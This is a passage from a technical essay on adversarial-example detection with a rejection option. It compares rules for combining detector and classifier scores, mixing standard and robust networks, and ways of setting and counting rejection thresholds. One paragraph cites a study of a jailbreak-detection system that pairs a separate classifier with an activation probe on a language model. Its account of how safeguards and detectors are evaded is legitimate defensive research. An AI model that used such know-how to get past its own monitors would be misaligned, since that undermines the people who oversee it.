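If o is below θ, the last entry is higher than max y and the system rejects the input; if o is above θ, the system outputs the classifier's top class. Suppose y = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and θ = 0.45. A detector score of 0.30 makes the last entry 0.95, so the system rejects the input. A score of 0.60 makes it 0.65, so the system outputs the second class. For a detector like Metzen and colleagues', which gives more suspicious inputs higher scores, θ − o becomes o − θ.

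Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, built a similar vector so that they could run an attack designed for ordinary classifiers against a classifier and a detector together. Their version uses logits, the raw scores that a network computes just before the softmax. The first N entries are the classifier's logits. The last is

(D + 1) · max logit

where D is positive if the detector considers the input adversarial and negative if it does not. With logits (2, 5, 1) and D = 0.4, the last entry is 7 and the input counts as rejected. With D = −0.2 it is 4, and the second class wins.

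This works only if the largest logit is positive. Subtracting 6 from every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it makes the logits (−4, −1, −5). With D = 0.4, the last entry is then −1.4, below −1, so the second class gets the highest score even though the detector flags the input. The additive version avoids this problem because subtracting a constant from all the logits lowers its last entry by the same amount.

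### Rejecting when the two disagree

A detector with c scores has a top class of its own, which may not be the classifier's. An agreement rule rejects the input when the two differ. It can be written as a stricter gate. If t is the classifier's class, o_t the detector's score for it, and r the detector's highest score for any other class, then

ω(y, o, θ) = [y; max y + max(θ, r) − o_t]

The input passes only if o_t is above both θ and r, which means that the detector also ranks t first.

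*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) uses a softer version. The system runs a triplet network, which learns to place images of the same class close together, alongside the classifier. It compares a new image with 50 random training images from each class, averages the similarities for each class, and turns the averages into probabilities with a softmax. It rejects the image if the two models' probabilities for the classifier's top class differ by 0.4 or more.

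Comparing probabilities does not always give the same result as comparing labels. If the classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.95 and the triplet network gives that class 0.52, the system rejects the image, although both models predict the same class. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.20, the system accepts the image, although the triplet network probably gives another class a higher probability.

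Requiring two models to agree can cause many ordinary inputs to be rejected. The triplet network agreed with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 90% of unperturbed images, so rejecting every image they label differently would remove about 10% of them before any threshold was applied. Some of those rejections would be useful, since at least one model must be wrong when two disagree. But LeNet was right on 99.0% of handwritten digits. If the agreement figure is for the same digits, at least nine in ten of the rejections would discard a correct LeNet answer.

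Agreement between two models also means little if the same change to an image misleads both. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018) raises this objection to methods that produce several models by switching off parts of a single network, because such models share most of their structure and similar attacks work on all of them. The paper instead proposes two independently trained classifiers with different architectures, which requires a second full model. A third, binary classifier receives both sets of softmax outputs and learns to recognize suspicious mismatches.

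The same objection applies to layer detectors, which use the defended network's own representations. In an experiment on a few digits, Feinman and colleagues found that the last-layer density for the original class fell during an attack while the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed at about the step where the network changed its prediction. A detector that chose the class with the highest density would therefore have switched to the wrong class at about the same time as the network, and an agreement rule would have caught few adversarial examples. Detectors that use earlier layers or a separate model should provide a more independent check.

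Rejection can also work without a second model. The method in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) runs a short attack on each input image, trying to change the classifier's prediction within a small radius. If the predicted class changes, the system rejects the image. In effect, it rejects inputs close to a boundary between classes. The attack requires several gradient steps for every input.

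### What each rule asks of an attacker

| | Detector scores alone | Gate | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | c detector scores | the classifier's class and one detector score | the classifier's class and c detector scores |
| Label | the detector's top class | the classifier's class | the class both rank first |
| Rejects if | no detector score exceeds θ | the detector score is too low | the top classes differ or the score is too low |
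| Attacker must | raise a wrong class above θ and above all others in the detector | make the classifier wrong without alarming the detector | make both rank the same wrong class first, with a detector score above θ |

In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) use one set of detectors in two of these ways. They train a detector for each class to tell natural images of that class from altered images of other classes. What they call integrated classification is a gate, in which the classifier predicts a class k and the system rejects the input if detector k scores it below a threshold. Their generative classifier doesn't use the original classifier. It assigns the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the input if that score is too low.

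The attack they designed against the generative classifier only has to raise the score of some wrong class's detector. Their attack on the gate first changes the image until the classifier is wrong, then targets the detectors, returning to the classifier whenever its prediction becomes correct again.

The gate can be less safe than the detector alone, even though the attacker has to fool two models. Suppose an attack on an image of A has produced classifier scores y = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and detector scores o = (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), with θ = 0.45. The detector alone would output A, which is correct. A gate that checks the detector's score for the classifier's class finds 0.5 for B, which is above the threshold, and outputs B. The agreement rule rejects the image. An undefended classifier is easy to fool, so the gate's extra condition adds little difficulty, and the attacker no longer has to push B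 above A in the detector.

At a given θ, any attack that gets past the agreement rule would also succeed against the detector alone and against this gate, because all three would output the same wrong class. The agreement rule is therefore at least as hard to fool as either of them, but it also rejects at least as many ordinary inputs. In a fair comparison, all three would have the same false rejection rate, so the agreement rule would generally need a lower θ, which would reduce its advantage. It is also the easiest of the three to force into rejecting an input, because an attacker only has to mislead one of the two models.

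Designers can often choose the combining rule after building the detector. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a group of models trained to agree on clean images and disagree on randomly perturbed ones. The group can supply the label itself when its members agree well enough. It can also serve only as a detector and pass accepted images to a separate, perhaps more powerful, classifier.

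### Scores on different scales

Unlike these three rules, the preprint's formula adds y to o whenever α is above zero, so the result depends on the scales of both lists. Support vector scores have no fixed range, while softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Logits can be any size, and only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner note that a network's probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude, while its logits usually vary by only one.

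Suppose a support vector detector returns o = (0.30, −0.20, −0.60), with α = 0.1 and θ = 0.4. The table shows one network output written in three ways.

| Form of y | y | o + 0.1·y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| probabilities | (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) | (0.30, −0.10, −0.60) | reject |
| logits | (4.1, 8.0, 3.4) | (0.71, 0.60, −0.26) | class A |
| logits minus 8 | (−3.9, 0, −4.6) | (−0.09, −0.20, −1.06) | reject |

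All three rows describe the same prediction, a 97% probability of B, but the system accepts the image as A when it uses the second. A value of α therefore can't be interpreted until the designer has fixed the form of both lists.

When the detector decides alone, θ has to suit only the detector's scale, but a threshold that suits one detector does not suit another. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, Crecchi and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.67 for a support vector machine and 0.86 for an RBF network to reject 10% of ordinary points. Scores for different classes may also not be comparable if a separate model produces each one. Yin and colleagues used a single threshold for all their detectors in tests but advise tuning one per detector in practice. A gate avoids adding unlike scores because it compares the scores in y only with each other and o only with its threshold.

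To put scores on a common scale, Feinman and colleagues standardize density and uncertainty to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before combining them, while Adam and colleagues convert similarities into probabilities with a softmax. But a softmax can hide differences. For example, two-class logits of (20, 10) and (16, 10) give nearly identical top probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.9975. When comparing an image with its rebuilt version, Meng and Chen solved this problem by dividing the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 10, the two probabilities in the example become 0.73 and 0.65.

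Scores in the same range are not necessarily comparable. If a support vector machine's scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1, its predictions at 0.9 may be right far more or less often than a network's predictions at a probability of 0.9. Calibration adjusts scores so that about 90% of inputs scoring 0.9 for a class belong to it. Designers usually calibrate on ordinary data, though, so the scores may not match these frequencies under attack.

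Pang and colleagues avoid this problem by training the second score to correct the first. They multiply the classifier's confidence by a learned factor between 0 and 1, trained so that the product matches the probability the classifier gives to the true class. If the classifier is right, the ideal factor is 1. If it gives a wrong class 0.95 and the true class 0.04, the ideal factor is 0.04/0.95, or about 0.042, and the product is 0.04. Both numbers then refer to the same probability, so no separate conversion is necessary. But Pang and colleagues train the factor together with the classifier, on adversarial examples, so their method doesn't leave a finished network unchanged.

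## What happens when the undefended classifier gets a vote

None of the eight defenses that Crecchi and colleagues analyzed adds the classifier's scores to the detector's, but their formula still determines what such a vote would do. The results in the next two parts are derivations from [o + α·y; θ], not published findings. They take y as probabilities, so the vote adds at most α to any class, and they assume that the detector scores in o are never negative. (Support vector scores would need rescaling first.)

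### With the threshold unchanged

Raising α from zero never lowers a class's score, and the rejection score stays at θ, so any class that exceeded θ before the vote still exceeds it. The vote can therefore turn rejections into acceptances but never the reverse. This means the false rejection rate cannot rise, but unfortunately the rejection rate for attacked inputs cannot rise either.

The attacked image of class A has o = (0.35, 0.35, 0.15), and the system rejects it at θ = 0.45. Suppose the classifier's output is y = (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) and α is 0.2. Then ω returns

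[0.356, 0.54, 0.154; 0.45]

Class B rises from 0.35 to 0.54 and passes the threshold, so the system accepts the image under the wrong label. B starts 0.10 below the threshold and gains 0.95α from the classifier's vote, so any α above about 0.105 causes the same error.

When α exceeds θ, the system accepts any input that the classifier labels with full confidence, because a class with probability 1 scores at least α even if the detector adds zero. At α = 0.5, a probability above 0.9 guarantees acceptance. With ten classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.1, so for α above 4.5 the system would never reject an input.

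The vote cannot change the chosen class if the detector's top class, t, leads every other class by more than α. Another class j can overtake t only if α(y_j − y_t) is larger than the detector's lead, o_t − o_j, and y_j − y_t is at most 1 because both are probabilities. The clear photograph of A, with o = (0.80, 0.10, 0.05), has a lead of 0.70, so at α = 0.2 no classifier output could make the system classify it as B or C.

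### After retuning the threshold

A designer who sets θ by the false rejection rate would reset it after adding the vote. If the classifier gives most clean inputs a probability near 1, the vote raises their winning scores by nearly α, so the threshold must rise to about θ + α to reject the same share of clean inputs.

The exact value lies between θ and θ + α. If the threshold stayed at θ, the system would reject no more clean inputs than before. At θ + α it would reject no fewer, because a class can pass that threshold only if its detector score alone is above θ. Written out, the system accepts class j at the higher threshold only if

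o_j > θ + α(1 − y_j)

A class with a classifier probability of 1 needs the same detector score as before, while a class with probability 0 needs α more, so the vote now favors agreement between the detector and the classifier without strictly requiring it. If clean images near the threshold typically get a probability of 0.95, the threshold in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.64. The attacked image scores only 0.54 for B, so the system rejects it again.

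The table compares the two rules on this image and four others. All five are images of A.

| Image of A | o | y | α = 0, θ = 0.45 | α = 0.2, θ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attacked, detector undecided | (0.35, 0.35, 0.15) | (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) | reject | reject |
| attacked, only the detector wrong | (0.30, 0.50, 0.10) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | B | reject |
| attacked, only the classifier wrong | (0.60, 0.50, 0.10) | (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) | A | B |
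| clean, detector narrowly wrong | (0.50, 0.52, 0.10) | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | B | A |
| clean, classifier unsure | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | A | reject |

The vote stops an attack that misleads only the detector, but it lets through one that misleads only the classifier. In the second case, the detector ranks A first, but B wins with a total of 0.69. When the classifier is nearly certain of a wrong class, that class can win even if the detector scores it almost α below the right one. Changing the threshold does not fix this, because the threshold only determines whether the system accepts the winner.

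On clean images, the classifier's vote can correct the detector when it is wrong by a small margin. The vote also causes some images to be rejected because the classifier scores two or more classes about equally, which is called ambiguity rejection. At α = 0, a detector that measures only distance from the training data would accept those images.

A large enough α turns the rule into the gate when the classifier puts all its probability on one class s and no detector score is above 1. Once θ + α reaches 1, which happens at α = 0.55 in the example, no other class can pass. The system then outputs s if o_s is above θ and rejects the input otherwise.

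Real classifiers are not always certain, and when α is very large, differences in their confidence mostly determine the decision. Dividing every score by α leaves the decision unchanged and turns the class scores into y_j + o_j/α. At α = 20, a detector score between 0 and 1 adds at most 0.05 to the probability. As α grows further, the detector's contribution approaches zero and the rule approaches a threshold on the classifier's confidence, which is a poor defense against attacks that produce confident errors.

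### Mixing a standard classifier with a robust one

The closest published research gives a vote to a standard classifier alongside a robust one. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, take two finished networks, one trained for accuracy and one trained to withstand attacks, and average their probabilities. With g for the standard network's probabilities, h for the robust network's, and λ for the robust network's weight (the paper's own α), the mix is

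(1 − λ)·g + λ·h

Dividing by λ gives h + ((1 − λ)/λ)·g without changing which class has the highest score. This has the same form as o + α·y, with the robust network in the detector's place and α = (1 − λ)/λ. Equal weights correspond to α = 1, and a robust weight of 0.8 corresponds to α = 0.25.

Their main lemma is that if the robust network's top class leads each other class by at least (1 − λ)/λ under every perturbation up to some radius r, the mix outputs the same class under all of those perturbations. In terms of ω, the required lead is α, the limit derived above. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the standard network gives a wrong class probability 1 and the right class probability 0. No smaller lead would be enough without an assumption about how the standard network behaves under attack.

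The lemma also shows why the robust network must have at least half the weight. If λ is below 1/2, the required lead α is above 1, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

To turn the lead into a guaranteed radius, Bai and colleagues use Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant L_j is the most that the robust network's probability for class j can change per unit of change in the input. If t is the top class, the mix keeps its prediction for all perturbations up to size

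r = min over j ≠ t of (h_t − h_j − α) / (L_t + L_j)

The vote reduces the lead by α before any attack. Randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input, gives a known Lipschitz constant. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, it is √(2/π), or about 0.80, in the ℓ2 norm. A lead of 0.8 then guarantees a radius of 0.50 without a vote, 0.38 with α = 0.2, and 0 with α = 0.8.

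All of this depends on mixing the networks' probabilities rather than their logits. The standard network can add at most 1 − λ to any class's mixed probability. If logits were mixed instead, an attacker could raise one of the standard network's logits until it outweighed the robust network, because logits have no upper limit. Mixing probabilities also gave the better balance between clean and attacked accuracy in the experiments.

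*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) attributes the accuracy gain from such a mix to the robust network's confidence. When the robust network classified attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, its top class led the runner-up by 0.768 on average, compared with only 0.434 when it misclassified clean images. If the undefended classifier's vote has a weight between these values, it can overturn many of the mistakes on clean images while leaving most of the correct answers under attack in place.

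In the same experiment, accuracy under an attack on the whole mix rose quickly as λ passed roughly 0.5, the point of equal weights. It went from near zero to more than 30%, about two-thirds of the robust network's own figure. The theorem would predict the change at this point, although the networks in this experiment had no certificate.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) widens the difference in confidence before mixing the two networks' outputs. It replaces the standard network's output with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest, then passes the robust network's logits through a formula with three adjustable numbers that shrinks small leads and enlarges big ones. The mix outputs the standard network's class unless the robust network scores another class higher by more than α.

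A search on a small set of images chose robust weights of 0.999 for CIFAR-10, 0.986 for CIFAR-100 and 0.997 for ImageNet, which correspond to α of about 0.001, 0.014 and 0.003. The size of α alone can understate the undefended classifier's influence. The formula has already pushed many of the robust network's uncertain leads close to zero, so even a tiny vote can decide those images.

Adaptive smoothing, the method in the longer 2023 paper, lets λ vary from image to image. A third network sets λ using representations from both classifiers. Bai and colleagues adapted this network from the adversarial-input detector of Metzen and colleagues, so the detector's output determines how the two classifiers are weighted instead of adding to the class scores. The paper proves that λ can be chosen so that the mix is right whenever either classifier is right, but the proof uses the true label to choose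 λ, so it doesn't show how to choose λ when the label is unknown.

The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The researchers adapted AutoAttack so that MixedNUTS's formula would not hide the gradients that attacks follow.

| Test set | Standard network | Robust network | Adaptive smoothing | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.23% / 68.06% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
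| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 85.21% / 38.72% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | – | 81.48% / 58.50% |

Adaptive smoothing used a slightly different robust network on CIFAR-10, with 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% under attack. The benefit was largest on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.87 points under attack, even though the standard network alone misclassified every attacked image.

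How well the variable weight resists attack depends heavily on the attacks used to train it. In a separate CIFAR-100 experiment, the robust network alone scored 36.98% under AutoAttack. The combined system was tested under a version of AutoAttack designed to also shift weight to the standard network. It scored 23.78% when the mixing network was trained on a simpler attack that did not account for the mixing network, and 32.80% when it was trained on components of AutoAttack.

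Later work applies the idea to mixtures of experts, networks that pass each input to one or more specialized subnetworks. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine a standard and a robust mixture of experts, again with at least half the weight on the robust one, and derive a certified bound for the combination. They also train the two models together, which loses the advantage of leaving a trained classifier unchanged. *Divided We Fall* (2025) lets the experts' weights vary with the input and reports a noticeably smaller loss of clean accuracy than with ordinary adversarial training.

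The mixes of Bai and of Zhang have no rejection class, so they assign a class to every input and output a wrong class as soon as its score exceeds the right one's. With a rejection class, the wrong class's score must also pass the threshold, which changes the theorem. If the threshold is θ + α, the system cannot output a wrong class j as long as o_j stays at or below θ under attack, because the undefended classifier's vote adds at most α. This holds for any α, even above 1.

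The guarantee weakens when the designer restores the old false rejection rate. If clean images typically get a probability of 0.95, the threshold is θ + 0.95α, and the guarantee holds only if the wrong class's detector score stays at or below θ − 0.05α. In the running example, this limit is 0.44 at α = 0.2 and falls to zero at α = 9. The guarantee also requires a bound on how much an attack can raise the detector's scores. This bound is hard to get for a layer detector because small adversarial changes can cause large shifts in the representations it uses.

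### Is the vote worth having?

The best argument for giving the classifier a vote is that it could raise clean accuracy. The classifier may be better than the detector at telling similar classes apart, so its vote could correct some of the detector's mistakes. The vote also adds almost no computation, because the system already has to run the classifier to get the layer representations. MixedNUTS, by contrast, has to run two full networks.

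But the gain may be small. In the FADER experiments, the undefended network was slightly more accurate than the detectors on clean data, and Crecchi and colleagues attribute the difference to clean images that the detectors wrongly rejected. Retuning the threshold after adding the vote keeps the rejection rate the same, so the vote could recover little of that loss.

A second argument is that fooling two models is harder than fooling one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives some support for this from a different field, the detection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a language model's safeguards). Its system combines a small separate classifier with a probe, a light classifier that uses the language model's internal activations. Together they let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than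 two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which probably explains much of the benefit.

An undefended classifier's vote adds little new information because its layer detectors share the same network. A detector that shares the classifier's network can still be useful. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for example, detects adversarial examples from inconsistencies between a network's own layers. But this evidence comes from comparing the layers, and adding the final prediction to the score would not capture it.

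*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a more extreme case of dependence. Its first design classified images by their distance to prototypes, but computed those prototypes from the standard classifier's predicted labels. The apparent robustness was an artifact of relying on the classifier's top class.

The strongest evidence against giving the classifier a vote is its confidence under attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bai and colleagues, the standard network's top class led the runner-up by an average of 0.982 on clean images it classified correctly. After a 20-step attack, it was right only 0.10% of the time, and its wrong answers had an average lead of 0.998. A wrong class would therefore get at least as large a vote as the right class usually gets on clean data, so retuning θ cannot separate the two.

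Another of their experiments suggests that the standard network stops being useful once it has even a small weight in the mix. They attacked mixes with different weights and then tested each network separately on the resulting images. The standard network did better than the robust one only when the robust network's weight was above 0.9967 (α below about 0.0033). With more weight on the standard network, the attacker had reason to mislead it too, and it was easier to mislead than the robust one. The exact threshold is specific to that pair of networks, but an attacker who knows the whole system would have the same incentive to mislead a classifier that votes alongside a detector.

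For an undefended classifier, α = 0 looks like the sensible default whenever robustness matters more than a small gain in clean accuracy. Giving the classifier a vote makes more sense if it is robust or if the detector's correct answers have large leads under attack, as the robust network's did.

Two recent designs vary the weight given to the original prediction. In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), the weight falls as disagreement grows. Its robustness results cover attacks computed on a substitute model, and the paper leaves an attack designed around the defense as an open problem. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) gives either full weight or none to the original prediction of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The system adds strong noise to an image and measures how far its representation moves, because at that noise level the representations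 of adversarial images move more than those of clean ones. If the movement is below a threshold, the system keeps CLIP's ordinary prediction. Otherwise, it switches to a defended prediction.

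## The rejection threshold and how rejections are counted

A higher rejection threshold θ stops more attacks but also rejects more harmless inputs. Designers usually choose θ by deciding how many harmless inputs they are willing to reject. The accuracy they report depends on whether they count a rejection as a success or a failure.

### Rejecting a chosen share of clean inputs

Sotgiu and colleagues set θ without using any adversarial examples. They run both NR and DNR on unperturbed images and choose the θ at which each rejects 10% of them, so the two defenses are compared at the same false rejection rate. Crecchi and colleagues use the same 10% for every detector in the FADER experiments.

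Suppose a designer has 20 validation images, and the five lowest winning scores are 0.38, 0.43, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.58. A θ of 0.45 rejects two of the 20, which is 10%. Suppose also that ten attacked images get winning scores of 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.41, 0.44, 0.46, 0.51, 0.57, 0.61 and 0.70, all for wrong classes. Moving θ then has these effects:

| θ | Clean images rejected | Attacked images rejected |
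|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.45 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.55 | 4 of 20 | 7 of 10 |

Twenty images are too few in practice. With 1,000, the false rejection rate on new images would typically differ from the target by about one percentage point, since √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1000) is about 0.0095. The validation images must also be new to the detector, because inflated scores on its training images would raise θ and make the system reject more than 10% of new inputs.

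Sotgiu and colleagues plot the same trade-off for NR and DNR on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Each curve shows accuracy under attack at one perturbation budget ε as the false rejection rate varies, and a dashed line marks the 10% rate they chose. Raising θ increases both the share of adversarial examples the system detects and the share of clean images it rejects. An owner can change θ without retraining, and so move along the curve, because Sotgiu's *Source code for secml.ml.classifiers.reject.c_classifier_dnr* appends θ to the combiner's scores as the last step.

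Other researchers define the quota differently. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* sets thresholds so that the system rejects 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images it would have classified correctly, and 1% for handwritten digits. Rejected mistakes don't count toward this quota. If the system would classify 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, the 5% quota allows it to reject 45 of those 900 and any number of the other 100. If it rejects 60 of the 100, its overall rejection rate is 10.5%. A 5% quota in this paper can therefore describe nearly the same system as a 10% quota in a paper that counts all rejected clean images.

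### Deriving the threshold from a cost

Chow's rule starts from what a rejection costs. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, give it in modern form: reject an input if the expected loss of the best prediction is higher than the cost of rejecting. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs ρ. If the most likely class has probability p, accepting it costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore reject when

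p < 1 − ρ

If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.8.

A rejection quota also implies a penalty for each rejection, even if nobody states it. If the scores were true probabilities and a 10% quota put the threshold at 0.7, the designer would be treating a rejection as 0.3 times as bad as an error. On a harder data set, the same quota might put the threshold at 0.5, and the implied penalty would rise to 0.5 even though the consequences of a rejection had not changed.

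A quota is attractive because the cost of rejection can be hard to state, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out. That paper also describes the bounded-improvement model, in which the designer sets a maximum error rate for accepted inputs and accepts as many as possible within it. The bounded-coverage model, which *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) also describes, sets a minimum share of inputs to accept and maximizes accuracy on them. Rejecting 10% of inputs resembles this model with a minimum of 90%, but the model maximizes accuracy on ordinary data, while the designer of a detector mainly wants accuracy under attack.

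A single θ can also reject some classes more often than others. It might reject 2% of trucks and 25% of cats and still meet an overall quota of 10%. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* instead learns a separate threshold for each class, subject to a randomness condition on the region the system rejects.

Chow's rule assumes that the designer knows the true distribution of the data, so it covers ambiguous inputs but not unfamiliar ones. Franc and Paplham propose a rule for unfamiliar inputs. Their predictor estimates how much worse its answer is likely to be than that of an ideal predictor that knows the distribution, and it rejects the input if this gap exceeds a set threshold. It would accept a smudge that even the ideal predictor could not read, because there is no gap, but it would generally reject an input far from all training data. This rule is closer than Chow's to what a distance-based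 detector does, but its derivation still assumes that new inputs come from the same random process as the training data.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction, which supplies the p-values in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, can also give an error rate for the accepted predictions. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show how for two classes. Their system keeps every class whose p-value is above a level δ and outputs the class if exactly one remains. If none remains, it makes a novelty rejection, and if both remain, an ambiguity rejection.

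In the strongest version of the method, the true class is missing from the remaining set with probability exactly δ. An empty set always misses it and a set of two never does, so all other misses fall on the sets with one class. The error rate of the accepted predictions is therefore

(δ − share of empty sets) / share of one-class sets

With δ = 0.05, 2% empty sets and 80% one-class sets, this comes to (0.05 − 0.02)/0.80, or 3.75%. The designer can estimate it without true labels, since it requires only counts of empty and one-class sets.

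The guarantee doesn't keep the rejection rate low. On a chemical data set, a nearest-neighbor conformal predictor produced one-class sets for at most about 40% of inputs at any δ and rejected the rest. The guarantee is also weaker for systems that calibrate once and then run on new data, because their actual error rate depends on which examples happened to be in the calibration set.

This all requires exchangeable data, meaning every ordering of the examples is equally probable. Calibration images and attacked images are not exchangeable, because the attacker chooses the attacked images after studying the system. An attacker who can lower the p-value of the true class and raise that of a wrong class can make every accepted prediction wrong, while the formula still gives 3.75%.

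Chow's rule fails for a similar reason. It is optimal only when p is the real probability that the class is correct, and a network's confidence under attack is not that probability.

The 10% quota holds up better because it covers only clean inputs. Whatever attackers do, the system still rejects about 10% of clean inputs, as long as clean inputs continue to resemble the validation images. A new camera could change that rate even without an attacker. The quota doesn't limit the share of attacked inputs that get through, which could be anywhere from none to all.

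### When a rejection counts as a success

Sotgiu and colleagues count a rejection as an error on clean data, because the system should have classified the image. For any ε above zero, every test image is an adversarial example, and they count the system as correct if it either rejects the image or outputs its original class.

A rejection counts as an error on a clean image and as a success on a perturbed one. Each rule is reasonable, but accuracy jumps where one replaces the other. Suppose a system accepts 88% of clean images with the right label, accepts 2% with a wrong one and rejects 10%. Its clean accuracy is 88%. If each image is then changed by an amount too small to affect any decision, accuracy rises to 98%, because the 10% that were rejected now count as successes.

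Crecchi and colleagues found that their detectors' accuracy rose at small ε, as in the iCub experiments, and they too attributed the rise to blind spots. The counting rule could produce some of this rise by itself, but it can't explain all of it for this kind of detector, because Sotgiu and colleagues saw the rejection rates of NR and DNR increase as small perturbations grew. Both papers plot rejection rates alongside accuracy, so at any ε above zero, readers can subtract the rejection rate from the accuracy to get the share of images that the system accepted and labeled correctly.

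In the extreme case, a system that rejects everything would score 0% on clean data and 100% at every ε above zero under these rules, so a graph that left out ε = 0 would make it look perfect.

### A puzzle in FADER's tables

The clean accuracies that Crecchi and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with their rejection threshold. If the system rejects 10% of clean images and rejections count as errors, accuracy cannot exceed 0.90. Yet seven of the detectors' 12 clean accuracies are higher, including those for handwritten digits: 0.984 for NR, 0.961 for DNR and 0.989 for FADER's faster version of DNR. Crecchi and colleagues nevertheless attribute the detectors' lower clean accuracy to wrongly rejected images, which suggests that they do count rejections as errors.

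The tables may give accuracy before the threshold was applied or accuracy on accepted images only, or they may count rejections as successes, as they do under attack. Alternatively, the detectors may have rejected fewer test images than intended, but if rejections count as errors, an accuracy of 0.989 would require a rejection rate of at most 1.1%.

The first three readings give similar results for the digits. Under any of them, the faster DNR accepts and correctly labels between 88.9% and 90% of clean digits if it rejects 10% of them. The uncertainty is larger for CIFAR-10, where DNR's listed accuracy is 0.913. DNR could accept and correctly label as few as 81.3% of clean images, if it would have classified every rejected image correctly, or as many as 90%, if the rejections removed all of its mistakes. Comparisons between detectors within a table should still be fair, because the same rule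 presumably applies to all of them.

### The proved trade-off

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) uses the same two counting rules to prove that gaining robustness by rejecting more inputs increases nominal error. Nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the system misclassifies or rejects, and adversarial error is the share of perturbed inputs that it misclassifies without rejecting. A system that always rejects has an adversarial error of 0 and a nominal error of 1.

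The theorem concerns two classes with known probability densities and a fixed boundary between them. In this setting, extending the rejection region on both sides of the boundary raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error.

The proof depends on how inputs in the added area are counted. Clean inputs there that the system used to classify correctly are now rejected, which counts as an error. Clean inputs that it misclassified were already errors, so rejecting them does not change the count. Perturbed inputs that it misclassified stop counting as errors. For the error on clean inputs to strictly increase and the error on perturbed inputs to strictly decrease, the added area must contain both clean inputs that were classified correctly and perturbed inputs that were misclassified. The theorem makes no assumption about how the attacker perturbs the inputs.

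Raising θ enlarges the rejection region in this way. With any number of classes, a higher θ can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the weak form of the result still holds, meaning that nominal error cannot fall and adversarial error cannot rise. This remains true if the attacker adapts to the new threshold, because any image that gets past the higher θ would also have got past the lower one. Al Makdah and colleagues tested the multi-class case on handwritten digits and found the trade-off in all four classifiers they trained.

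The theorem doesn't establish how much nominal error rises when the rejection region grows. If the added area contains 0.1% of clean inputs and 40% of attacked ones, nominal error barely rises, and a good detector finds such areas. In a one-dimensional example, Al Makdah and colleagues computed the best rejection region for each level of nominal error, and it gave a lower adversarial error than an arbitrary region with the same nominal error. The theorem also holds the boundary between classes fixed, so it doesn't compare rejection with moving that boundary.

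Their digit experiment also suggests some systems are much more sensitive to the threshold than others. The classifier with the loosest limit on how fast its output could change rejected about a tenth of the input space at a confidence threshold of 0.95, but all of it at 1. For the smoothest classifier, the rejected share grew at an almost constant rate as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 1.

### Requiring the clean input to be right

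Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, combines the two counting rules into one measure, the robust risk with detection. Write F(x) for the system's decision on a clean input x with true class t. The risk at budget ε is the probability that

F(x) ≠ t, or F(x′) is neither t nor a rejection for some x′ within distance ε of x

The system therefore succeeds on an image only if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies each permitted altered version. Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk. A system that rejects everything now has a risk of 1, because it never classifies a clean input correctly.

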